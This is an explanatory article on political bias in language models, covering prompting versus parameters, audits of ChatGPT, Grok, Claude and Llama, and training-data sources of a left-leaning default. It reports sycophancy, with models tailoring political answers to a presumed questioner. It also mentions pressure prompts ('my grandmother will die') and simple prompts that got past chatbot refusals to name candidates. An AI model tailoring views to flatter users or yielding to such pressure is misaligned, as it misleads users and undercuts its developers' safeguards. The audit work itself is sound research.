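# Biases stored in a language model's parameters, and how far prompting can correct them

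## What does it mean for a bias to be stored in a model's parameters?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their answers show tendencies that no programmer wrote into the models. For example, a model may associate nursing with women and engineering with men, or favor one side in a political dispute. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) reports that every model in its sample leaned left by default.

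Tendencies like these come from training, which is slow and expensive. Changing the prompt, the text given to the model, costs almost nothing, so people who want more even-handed answers can start by adding an instruction to be fair or a few examples of balanced answers. How much this helps depends on what training leaves in the model and what a prompt can change.

### Parameters and training

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. After "The capital of France is", almost all the probability goes to "Paris". After "The nurse picked up the chart because", some goes to "she", some to "he" and some to "they". A gender bias is a lopsided split between pronouns in a case like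 this.

The computation consists of many multiplications and additions, and the numbers that determine its outcome are the model's parameters, or weights. GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion of them. A tendency such as favouring higher pensions lies in how the parameters combine, rather than being recorded as an opinion in any one of them. The simplest way to find it is to run the model and look at its answers.

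Developers set a model's parameters in two phases, described in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, 2026). In pretraining, the model predicts how books, news articles, computer code and forum conversations continue, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to improve those predictions. The result is a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the parameters again, using dialogues between a user and an assistant, to make helpful and accurate responses more likely and harmful ones less likely. Both phases change the same parameters, so a preference in the finished assistant can come from either. An ordinary conversation with the assistant does not change its parameters.

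### What a prompt changes

Marks and colleagues say that a prompt *conditions* the model, meaning that the same computation runs on a different input, so different continuations become probable. They mention that developers made an early, rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, and the base model continued the pattern. Without those conversations, the model would stop acting as an assistant, because its parameters hadn't changed.

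Researchers call this in-context learning, and each worked example in the prompt a demonstration. Most later work uses terms defined by Brown and colleagues. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains several (for GPT-3, typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit). They distinguished all three from fine-tuning, which is further training that updates the parameters. Demonstrations alone can raise accuracy. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with a zero-shot prompt, 68.0% with a one-shot prompt and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt.

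Chatbots usually also receive a system prompt, which contains standing instructions and comes before the user's message. In an example from *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the system prompt asks for healthy recipes, the user asks what to cook, and the chatbot suggests something healthy. The company that built the model can write one layer of these instructions, and a firm that builds an app on the model can add another. These layers take precedence over the user's request, and the user normally doesn't see them. A system prompt is still input, so it does not change the model's parameters.

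### Stored preferences, with an example

A stored preference is a tendency, produced by a model's parameters, to favour one answer when the prompt gives no reason to. "Preference" here means only that the model gives the answer a higher probability, not that it wishes for anything. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) uses a similar definition. Its "pre-training preference" is the model's zero-shot prediction, which rests on relationships learned in pretraining and stored in the parameters.

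In a hypothetical case, someone asks an assistant "Should the government spend more on health insurance subsidies? Answer yes or no" in a thousand separate conversations, and it answers "yes" about 800 times. The prompt contains no argument for either answer and no hint about who is asking, so the 80% rate of "yes" answers is the model's stored preference, at least for this wording.

Suppose we put four demonstrations about geography before the question: "Is Lima in Peru? Yes. Is Oslo in Spain? No. Does the Nile flow through Egypt? Yes. Is Iceland landlocked? No." The answers are correct and evenly divided between "yes" and "no". They show that a reply should be one word long and that both words occur. They contain no information about insurance subsidies, so we would expect "yes" to stay near 80%. Unbiased demonstrations add no new bias, but that doesn't make them evidence against a bias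 the model already has.

Demonstrations can change a model's output a great deal without changing its preference between answers. Suppose a base model, which has had no training as an assistant, puts 8% of its probability on "yes", 2% on "no" and 90% on other continuations, such as a second question. With the four demonstrations in the prompt, it might put 76% on "yes", 19% on "no" and 5% on everything else. The format is now right, but "yes" is still four times as likely as "no". *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) reports this change of format in real models. Without examples, "yes" and "no" were usually not even among a base model's ten most likely tokens. With 60 answered questions in the prompt, the probability was concentrated on those two words.

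Something similar happens with facts. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) examines cases in which a document in the prompt contradicts an answer the model learned in training. Demonstrations of the task improved performance with the documents but did not reduce the influence of the stored answer. On two sets of questions, Meta's Llama 2 70B kept its stored answer more often with demonstrations than without. The models are now old, and their prompts held only two to eight demonstrations, so the result illustrates the mechanism better than it describes current systems.

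Real measurements are harder to interpret than the invented case, because demonstrations also shift a model's answers for reasons unrelated to their subject. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small version of GPT-3, given three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the other three. In the subsidy case, four geography questions, the last answered "no", might lower the 80% to 65%. An observer could mistake that for a partial correction of the bias, but putting the same four questions in another order might undo it.

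Zhao and colleagues also exposed a bias toward one label in GPT-3. They put one negative and one positive example in the prompt, then replaced the review to be judged with the string "N/A". Although there was no review to judge, GPT-3 assigned a probability of 61.8% to "Positive". The researchers stress that this figure is specific to that prompt and changes with the examples, their order and the format.

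A fair objection to the idea of a stored preference is that no prompt is perfectly empty. Haller and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two paraphrases of the statement that innocent people have nothing to fear from state security measures, and its zero-shot answer flipped from "no" to "yes". The base version of OLMo, another openly available model, answered "no" in all 1,222 of their trials with the full set of examples, whatever the question, which looks more like a preference for a word than a political view. They conclude that the idea of a single, inherent bias is doubtful and that bias depends on how one builds the prompt. Outside testers of commercial chatbots also cannot see the system prompt, so they cannot know whether it already favours an answer. The concept is still useful, but one answer to one wording is weak evidence of a stored preference. A tilt that persists across paraphrase,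 reordering and a change of format is much better evidence.

### What "prompting cannot remove the bias" can mean

The sentence "prompting cannot remove the bias" runs together three claims that call for different evidence.

Saying that a bias is stored in a model's parameters can mean that prompting leaves those parameters unchanged. This is true by definition. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) notes that prompting "modifies inputs rather than model parameters". But this tells us very little about whether prompting can correct biased output, since asking for an answer in French also changes the output without changing the parameters.

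Saying that a bias is stored in a model's parameters can mean that no prompt will make the model's answers neutral. This is a strong empirical claim, because a single successful prompt refutes it for the question concerned. The instruction "always answer no" would very likely end the lean towards "yes" on insurance subsidies, but the result would not be neutral. It is harder to find a prompt that brings the answers close to the desired value without overshooting it or making the answers worse in other ways. Researchers who report failure have shown it only for the prompts and models they tried, and another prompt may do better.

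It can also mean that the bias returns when the topic, task or format differs from the one the prompt was tuned for. Suppose a developer finds demonstrations that bring the subsidy question to exactly 50%. With those demonstrations still in place, the model may lean as much as before on rent control. It may also lean when a user asks for an essay or a summary of a parliamentary debate on subsidies instead of a one-word verdict. The developer can find out only by measuring bias on questions other than the one used to tune the prompt. Experiments can establish whether a prompt reaches neutral and whether its effect carries over to other topics, tasks and formats, and the following sections present evidence on both.

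A bias can be corrected in two ways. *Offsetting* uses the prompt to change the biased answer but leaves the stored preference in place. *Removal* changes the model so that the preference no longer shows under ordinary prompts. A cook whose kitchen scale reads 50 grams heavy can subtract 50 every time and get the right weight, so repairing the scale would not improve that cook's cakes. It would help anyone else who uses the scale without knowing to subtract.

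Saying that a bias has been removed is also a claim about how the model behaves, and changing the parameters does not guarantee removal. A developer who retrains a model only on the subsidy question may find that its answers on rent control are just as biased as before. In that case, the wider preference remains despite the change to the parameters.

### Biased relative to what?

Saying that a model's parameters store a bias assumes that we know what a neutral answer would look like. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that bias is a deviation from a standard, which writers often leave unstated, with "a silent 'relative to'". They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson in which 82% of 189 papers on bias in AI gave no working definition of the term.

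Studies that state a standard for judging bias choose different ones. Sivakumar and colleagues use equal treatment. They give a model sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, compare how often it matches an occupation to a male pronoun and to a female one, and consider it fair if the two rates are equal. Accuracy can serve as a second standard for the sentences that allow only one reading, but not for the ambiguous ones, which have no right answer. They found that Llama 3 8B's preferences match stereotypes that the test's designers took from US employment statistics. A reader who wanted the model to reflect the labour market might accept this pattern, but it is a bias under the equal treatment standard.

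Haller and colleagues measure bias by comparing a model's answers with those of 192 elected members of the Swiss parliament. Their score is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who answered "yes". Roughly nine in ten members agreed that digitalisation offers more opportunities than risks. A model that answered "yes" to that statement 80% of the time would lean towards "no" by about ten points on this measure, but towards "yes" by 30 points if the standard were an even split. The choice of standard reverses the direction of the bias even though the model's answers are the same. A sample of ordinary voters might give a third figure.

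The choice is especially awkward for political questions. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are also political positions, and taking no position tends to favour whichever side is stronger. They propose approximating neutrality, for example by having the model decline to answer, present every reasonable view, or label its own answer as slanted. Anthropic sets its own target in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it says it wants its model to be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". A percentage of "yes" answers isn't enough to check this without also asking people what they think of the replies.

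The standard therefore affects which prompts count as successful. A system prompt that made the assistant decline the subsidy question every time would achieve one of the approximations that Fisher and colleagues describe. Haller and colleagues' score could not record those refusals because it requires a "yes" or a "no".

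## How well documented is the political leaning of ChatGPT and other models?

Researchers began giving ChatGPT political questionnaires within weeks of its release in November 2022. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, trace the earliest such test to a blog post that David Rozado published that December. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte followed in January 2023, using mainly Dutch and German voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters to parties by asking whether they agree with a list of statements. They also used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and uses them to score respondents on an economic scale (left to right) and a social one (libertarian to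 authoritarian). The test placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter.

Santurkar and colleagues used questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to compare models with people. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), the leading models' answers were closer to those of educated, liberal respondents than to those of the general public.

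The models in these audits are long out of date. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies up to February 2024 that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and seven tested nothing else. But a left lean was still being reported in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. According to The New Republic, Meta said that the big models all lean left and advertised its new model's tilt as "comparable to Grok", the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

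### What readers think of the answers

A questionnaire records which option a model picks, but most users read paragraphs. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of chatbots' written answers. The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, such as abortion and gun control, and took 200 questions about them from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. Five models answered with minimal prompting. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues, read one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to a score between 0 and 1. They define an answer as neutral if both sides approve of it equally, at the highest level that any answer can reach.

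| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, told to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

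(Differences come from unrounded scores where Stray and colleagues give them.)

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. Conservatives hardly marked down the answers that presented both sides, so a lower opinion of AI in general doesn't seem to explain the difference. GPT had the largest gap of the five, but it was less than half the gap for an answer that deliberately took the liberal side (last row).

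Grok's near-zero gap comes partly from opposite leans that cancel out. Liberals approved of its answers more than conservatives did on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, while conservatives approved more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Its answers were not especially popular either, since on 19 of the 20 issues, another answer in the study got higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. The other models' leans also varied by issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the five models got higher approval from conservatives.

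A ranking of models by political lean can change completely depending on how the lean is measured. Meta had promised that Llama would have a tilt like Grok's, and Törnberg and Schimmel found Llama 4 Maverick much closer to the centre on the Political Compass Test than the five other models they tried. But when readers judged the default answers of five models, only GPT's had a larger liberal gap than Llama's.

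### Votes in parliament and at the ballot box

Most of this work is American. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) looked at Europe. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish, along with each party's votes. They reduced each motion to its proposal, so that persuasive preambles would not sway the models, and told the models to reply only "for" or "against", or, for Spanish motions, to abstain. They counted how often the models voted with each party. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones, such as the PVV in the Netherlands and Vox in Spain.

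These were old or small models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and several open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so we can conclude little about current flagships from the result. Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that tends to answer "for" will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, whatever their politics. Chen and colleagues also gave the models the same motions with each one attributed to a named party, and compared the answers with those given when no party was mentioned. Support fell most consistently when the named party was right-wing, and GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. A general tendency to answer "for" would not single out right-wing parties in this way, though the pattern shows a bias against a party's label and not necessarily against its policies.

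On October 21, 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times per race. The question ended, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises an October 24 TechCrunch report. Both models usually picked the same party even in districts that leaned heavily the other way, though less often. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

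Those percentages leave out refusals. 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that, out of 1,437 answers each, GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times. GPT named a Democrat 1,082 times, or 75% of all its answers, and Grok named a Republican 952 times, or 66%. The IBTimes UK title *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) is therefore too strong. The split is still very large, since GPT named a Republican only 29 times.

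It is less clear how much of this split is stored preference, because both models could search the web. According to Bot Mutiny, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok's answers may therefore reflect what it had just read, although it chose what to search for, and those choices could reflect a stored preference. Convovo also ran a version with search turned off and the candidates listed with their parties. 林 reports that Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because this version changed both the search setting and the question, it cannot show which change caused the refusals.

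OpenAI objected that Convovo had run the test through the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own products, with a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation. ChatGPT itself declines to answer that question, and the company says it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports this reply and a comment from Parikh, who said that simple prompts got past the refusals in the consumer apps and that the recommendations then largely matched the earlier ones. OpenAI is right about what an ordinary user sees, but a refusal does not show that the model has no political lean, and a firm that builds on the API may not get the refusal.

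OpenAI's 2025 bias evaluation used about 500 prompts written with five different political slants and graded the answers for bias, according to Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, the technology journalist Vivek reports, and it tests its models with paired prompts that ask for opposing positions. Such tests are closer to ordinary use than demanding that a model name a candidate. However, Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' benchmarks as proprietary and opaque. They add that the benchmarks do not rigorously define terms such as "bias" and "neutral" or ask people what they think of the answers. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on their own tests.

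### Forced choices and single runs

Convovo's instruction not to hedge and Chen and colleagues' choice of "for" or "against" both work much like a forced-choice test, a questionnaire that makes the model pick one of the listed answers without qualifying it. Röttger and colleagues object to such tests, arguing that a side the model takes only when forced is a poor guide to its values. Ten of the 12 early Political Compass studies used forced choice.

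To see how much forcing a choice matters, the researchers first gave the 62 propositions and four options to ten models from 2023 without telling them to choose. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth picked one once. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, failed to choose about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that did not fit the format. The model argued both sides in 63% of them, argued one side in 22%, and refused outright in only 6%. They then pressed the models to choose, in one version adding "or I will lose my job and my grandmother will die". GPT-3.5 mostly picked options, whereas GPT-4 almost never did.

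Small changes in wording also moved the scores. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, rather than how it "perceives" a proposition, shifted its economic score from -1.5 to -3.2 and its social score from -1.9 to -4.4, on scales where negative means left and libertarian. This change is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Röttger and colleagues also dropped the multiple-choice format and asked for things like blog posts, still requiring a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when choosing an option but mostly disagreed when writing freely, and the reverse never happened. On economic propositions, two-thirds of these changes were from left to right.

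This is a serious objection to any exact position on the compass, but a weaker one to the claim that models lean left at all. Both models that Röttger and colleagues examined closely stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten multiple-choice wordings. Stray and colleagues showed readers free-text answers with no forced format, and four of the five models still leaned liberal.

A questionnaire can also mislead when an auditor runs it only once. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families under 300 configurations, varying the language, instructions, option order and other details. They first submitted 372 random answer sheets to the test's website to work out how it computes scores. This showed that a model that always picks the first option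 scores 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from -10 to +10. To cancel out such patterns, the researchers presented every question in four arrangements of options and labels and averaged the results.

They split the uncertainty in a score into two parts. If C is the score and s is the configuration of the prompt, then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s]).

The first term is the variation an auditor would see by running the same prompt repeatedly. The second is the variation in the average score from one prompt to another, which repeating a single prompt can't reveal. An auditor can eliminate the first term by having the model always give its most probable answer, which makes the test look perfectly repeatable. Debevc and colleagues found that the uncertainty then shows up as greater sensitivity to the wording. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8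 points.

After this averaging, the larger models still came out on the libertarian left. The smallest, a Gemma model with one billion parameters, scored near zero, at the centre. A score near zero can mean that a model is balanced or that it isn't responding to the questions. Half of this model's individual answers leaned towards the libertarian left and half leaned away from it, which is the split random answering would produce. For the largest Gemma model, about 70% leaned towards the libertarian left.

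The effect of the format is inconsistent. In a small matched comparison, Qwen models that reasoned in writing before choosing an option scored about 1.9 points further left on economics than models that chose directly. But Röttger and colleagues had found that free writing moved economic answers to the right. Researchers therefore can't correct an old forced-choice result by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

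### Who the model takes the questioner to be

Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that sycophancy also affects political audits. A bare multiple-choice question about abortion looks like something a researcher would send, so a model might give the answer a researcher would probably want.

One study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 on three instruments: the Political Compass Test, a 25-question Pew quiz that sorts people into political types, and 1,540 Pew survey questions that Democrats and Republicans had also answered. For the survey questions, it used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a model's answers were from each party's. This distance depends on how much of one set of answers would have to shift, and how far along the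 scale of options, to match the other set.

With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. When the researchers put the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, the share fell to 14–43%, depending on the model. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85–93%. Measured by distance, the average shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left.

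To explain this unevenness, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to identify the likely questioner when the prompt did not say who it was. In 94% of 353 replies, the models named a researcher, a pollster or an academic. When they were asked which option that person wanted to hear, 75% of their answers named the option that Democrats prefer. The figure was 87% for a declared progressive and 19% for a declared conservative. The researchers conclude that audits partly measure how models adapt their answers to a presumed left-leaning questioner. Telling a model that the questioner is progressive then changes little, because its answers were already adapted to one.

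Törnberg and Schimmel also point to a correlation of 0.80 between how far left a model started and how far right it moved after the conservative introduction. They argue that a model with firm left-wing views should resist moving, so this pattern suggests accommodation. This is the weakest part of their case. With only six models, the usual 95% interval for such a correlation runs from about zero to 0.98. Part of the correlation also follows from how movement is calculated. If every model ended up in the same place, the ones that began further left would have moved further, whatever the reason. They note that the correlation could also be a ceiling-and-floor effect, since models near one end of a scale have more room to move away from it. Their sample did not include Grok, the obvious model for checking whether the pattern reverses when the starting point is on the right.

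Some of their own results suggest that much of the lean does not depend on the models treating the questioner as an academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, they tried introductions from an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree filling in a mailed survey. The introduction from a conservative Republican had moved the answers by 0.47 on the distance measure. The ordinary American and the retiree moved them by about 0.03, and the student by almost nothing. If the left lean came mainly from tailoring answers to a professor, the retiree should have moved them more.

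Even where the explanation holds, the stored preference remains. If a model assumes that a questioner wants a Democratic answer when it has only a multiple-choice format to go on, it learned that assumption in training. But the explanation does change the prediction for real use, since people reveal things about themselves as they talk.

Timoneda tested this in a preregistered study of 7,500 scripted conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and three open models. The topics ranged from abortion and Catalan independence to pineapple on pizza. The simulated users never named a party. On abortion, for example, they revealed their views over several turns of small talk, then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies, and a reply that set out both sides without taking one counted as a refusal.

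When the user had revealed nothing, five of the six assistants declined to take a position on abortion at least 98% of the time. Only GPT regularly took one. Its answers averaged 6.8 on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, above the registered neutral range of 4 to 6. A forced-choice test would have produced a score for all six. Timoneda also warns against the common practice of scoring refusals at the midpoint, because an assistant that never answers then looks the same as one that gives everybody a moderate answer or one that tells liberals and conservatives opposite things.

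GPT's answers depended heavily on the user, averaging 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives, about 1.6 points above and 2 points below its default. These shifts are similar in size, unlike the eight-to-one imbalance that Törnberg and Schimmel measured. The result suggests that the imbalance is not universal, though it covers only one topic, and a stated party identity may work differently from an opinion that emerges in conversation.

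Grok took a position on abortion in only 15% of its answers. Those answers ranged from 0.1 for strong conservatives to about 4 for strong liberals, so even liberal users got an answer on the restrictive side, which a model that merely echoed its user would not give. But the estimate rests on few answers, and Timoneda shows that the missing ones could in principle change it. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3% of its answers to everyone else.

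Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents preliminary results from a Princeton audit that used the ChatGPT accounts of 160 real people, rather than scripted users, in the last days before the midterms. A browser extension sent each election question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Asking twice in each setting shows how much answers vary by chance. Two AI judges rated each answer from -3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without knowing which answers had used memory.

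Memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by only 0.10 standard deviations on average, though some individual changes were much larger. One Democrat in Michigan who asked for voting advice got an answer rated 0 without memory and -3 with it. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for made an outright recommendation, and both came with memory on. For endorsements, at least, this supports OpenAI's point that the API test does not describe ChatGPT. The average effect of memory is also much smaller than the reversals Törnberg and Schimmel found. A user who declares themselves a conservative Republican can flip a model's answers to a questionnaire, but what ChatGPT remembers about its actual users barely changes what they read about an election on average. The comparison isolates the effect of memory, though, so it would not detect a slant that every user receives.

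### Direction, exceptions and size

The evidence for a left-of-centre default is strong because the tests that find it have different flaws. The leaning appears in ratings of free-text answers, so forced choices alone cannot explain it. It also appears in votes on Norwegian motions, which do not depend on American survey panels. It persisted when Debevc and colleagues rearranged the options, so it is not just a fixed habit about option order. The leaning is also common across models, as Timoneda shows by citing a 2026 audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 25 of 26 models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass.

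Grok is the main exception, and it has not always been one. An early audit found that it leaned left, and in 2023 xAI promised to make it more neutral. By 2025 its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right, according to Timoneda, who also compared two releases directly. Grok 3 had accommodated liberal users on abortion, and Grok 4.3 stopped doing so while continuing to accommodate conservatives. A developer can evidently change a model's lean from one version to the next, so an audit describes a particular release. (Which stage of training produces the lean is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

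The size of the lean is much less certain than its direction. Timoneda also cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. GPT's lean shows up as 12 points of approval among American readers and as a near-total preference for Democrats when a prompt demands a name. These results measure different things and can't be converted into each other. Checking whether a prompt has reduced a model's lean therefore requires running the same test before and after, in several wordings, and counting refusals separately. Otherwise a prompt that only makes the model decline more often could seem to make it more balanced.

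## At which stage of training does the leaning arise?

A left-of-centre default could come from pretraining or from post-training, and the source determines what a developer would have to change. The two stages can differ greatly in scale, as in OLMo 3, a model whose training data is published by its developer, the Allen Institute for AI. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists about 4 terabytes of text for the main part of OLMo 3's pretraining, but only 3 gigabytes for supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. If the lean comes from the fine-tuning data, the developer can rebalance the examples and repeat a fairly short training run. If it comes from the pretraining data, the developer has to filter a huge collection of web text and start again,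 or try to train the lean away afterwards.

### Political content in the training text

Ceron and colleagues examined six datasets behind OLMo 3 7B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B. They picked these models because the models' training texts do not overlap, so a skew in all of them could not come from one shared source. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and the researchers used Gemma's label when the two disagreed. "Neutral" covered every document without an evident left or right stance, including the large majority that had nothing to do with politics.

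| Dataset | Where developers used it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
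| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, training on preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

Left-leaning documents are 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The ratio is roughly two to one in pretraining text, and the highest ratios all come from post-training data. The post-training sets contain less political material overall, but that material is much more one-sided.

On news articles that people had already rated, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pretraining sets, which required no classifier, and found a skew in the same direction.

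To compare the data with the models, they used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, sorted into eight policy areas such as migration and social welfare. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, across 72 combinations of wording and instruction. For the training text, they calculated a stance on each policy as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. Across the eight areas, the stance of the data and the stance of the model had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. The OLMo base model already correlated with its pretraining data at 0.91 to 0.92, and the figure rose only to 0.96 for the fine-tuned model and its own data. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that the match between data and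 answers is largely in place by the end of pretraining.

A correlation over eight policy areas is weak evidence for that conclusion, and for Pythia the result (0.66) was not statistically significant. A bigger problem is that the datasets contain very similar stances. The four pretraining sets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and the post-training sets lean the same way. A model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own, so the correlation doesn't show which dataset or training stage the model's views came from. Ceron and colleagues say that their result does not establish a cause.

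Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, ran a narrower comparison on 32 US Supreme Court cases about subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, they had survey answers from at least 1,500 Americans on whether the Court had decided correctly. They searched five pretraining collections for documents about the case, had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the decision, and asked eight instruction-tuned models for their own view 30 times. Only two of these models, both early versions of OLMo, had been trained on exactly the text that the researchers searched. Their answers correlated with the views in that text, as rated by Llama, at 0.57 and 0.63, significantly more than with the survey answers.

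GPT-4o's answers also correlated with three of the collections, although OpenAI has not disclosed what GPT-4o trained on. This again suggests that large collections of web text resemble one another politically, so a match with one of them is weak evidence of where a model got its views. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, which favours pretraining as the source, but Ceron and colleagues found a very strong correlation with such data for OLMo 3.

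### Base models and the assistants made from them

A more direct test is to put the same questions to a base model and to the assistant built from it. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* with Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each model to support or oppose policies from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Each model answered every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first. The researchers then placed the models on a left-right scale that they had derived from the voters' answers.

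On the 2022 questions, the average strong Democrat scored −3.06 and the three tuned models clustered around −2.75. The tuned versions of Qwen, Falcon and Llama were 3.4, 2.9 and 1.0 points to the left of their base versions. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the partisan pattern or substantially amplifies it.

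The claim that post-training introduces the lean fits Qwen and Falcon better than Llama. Llama's base version already scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between the averages for weak and strong Democrats. Measured from the scale's zero point, more than half of the tuned model's lean was present before post-training.

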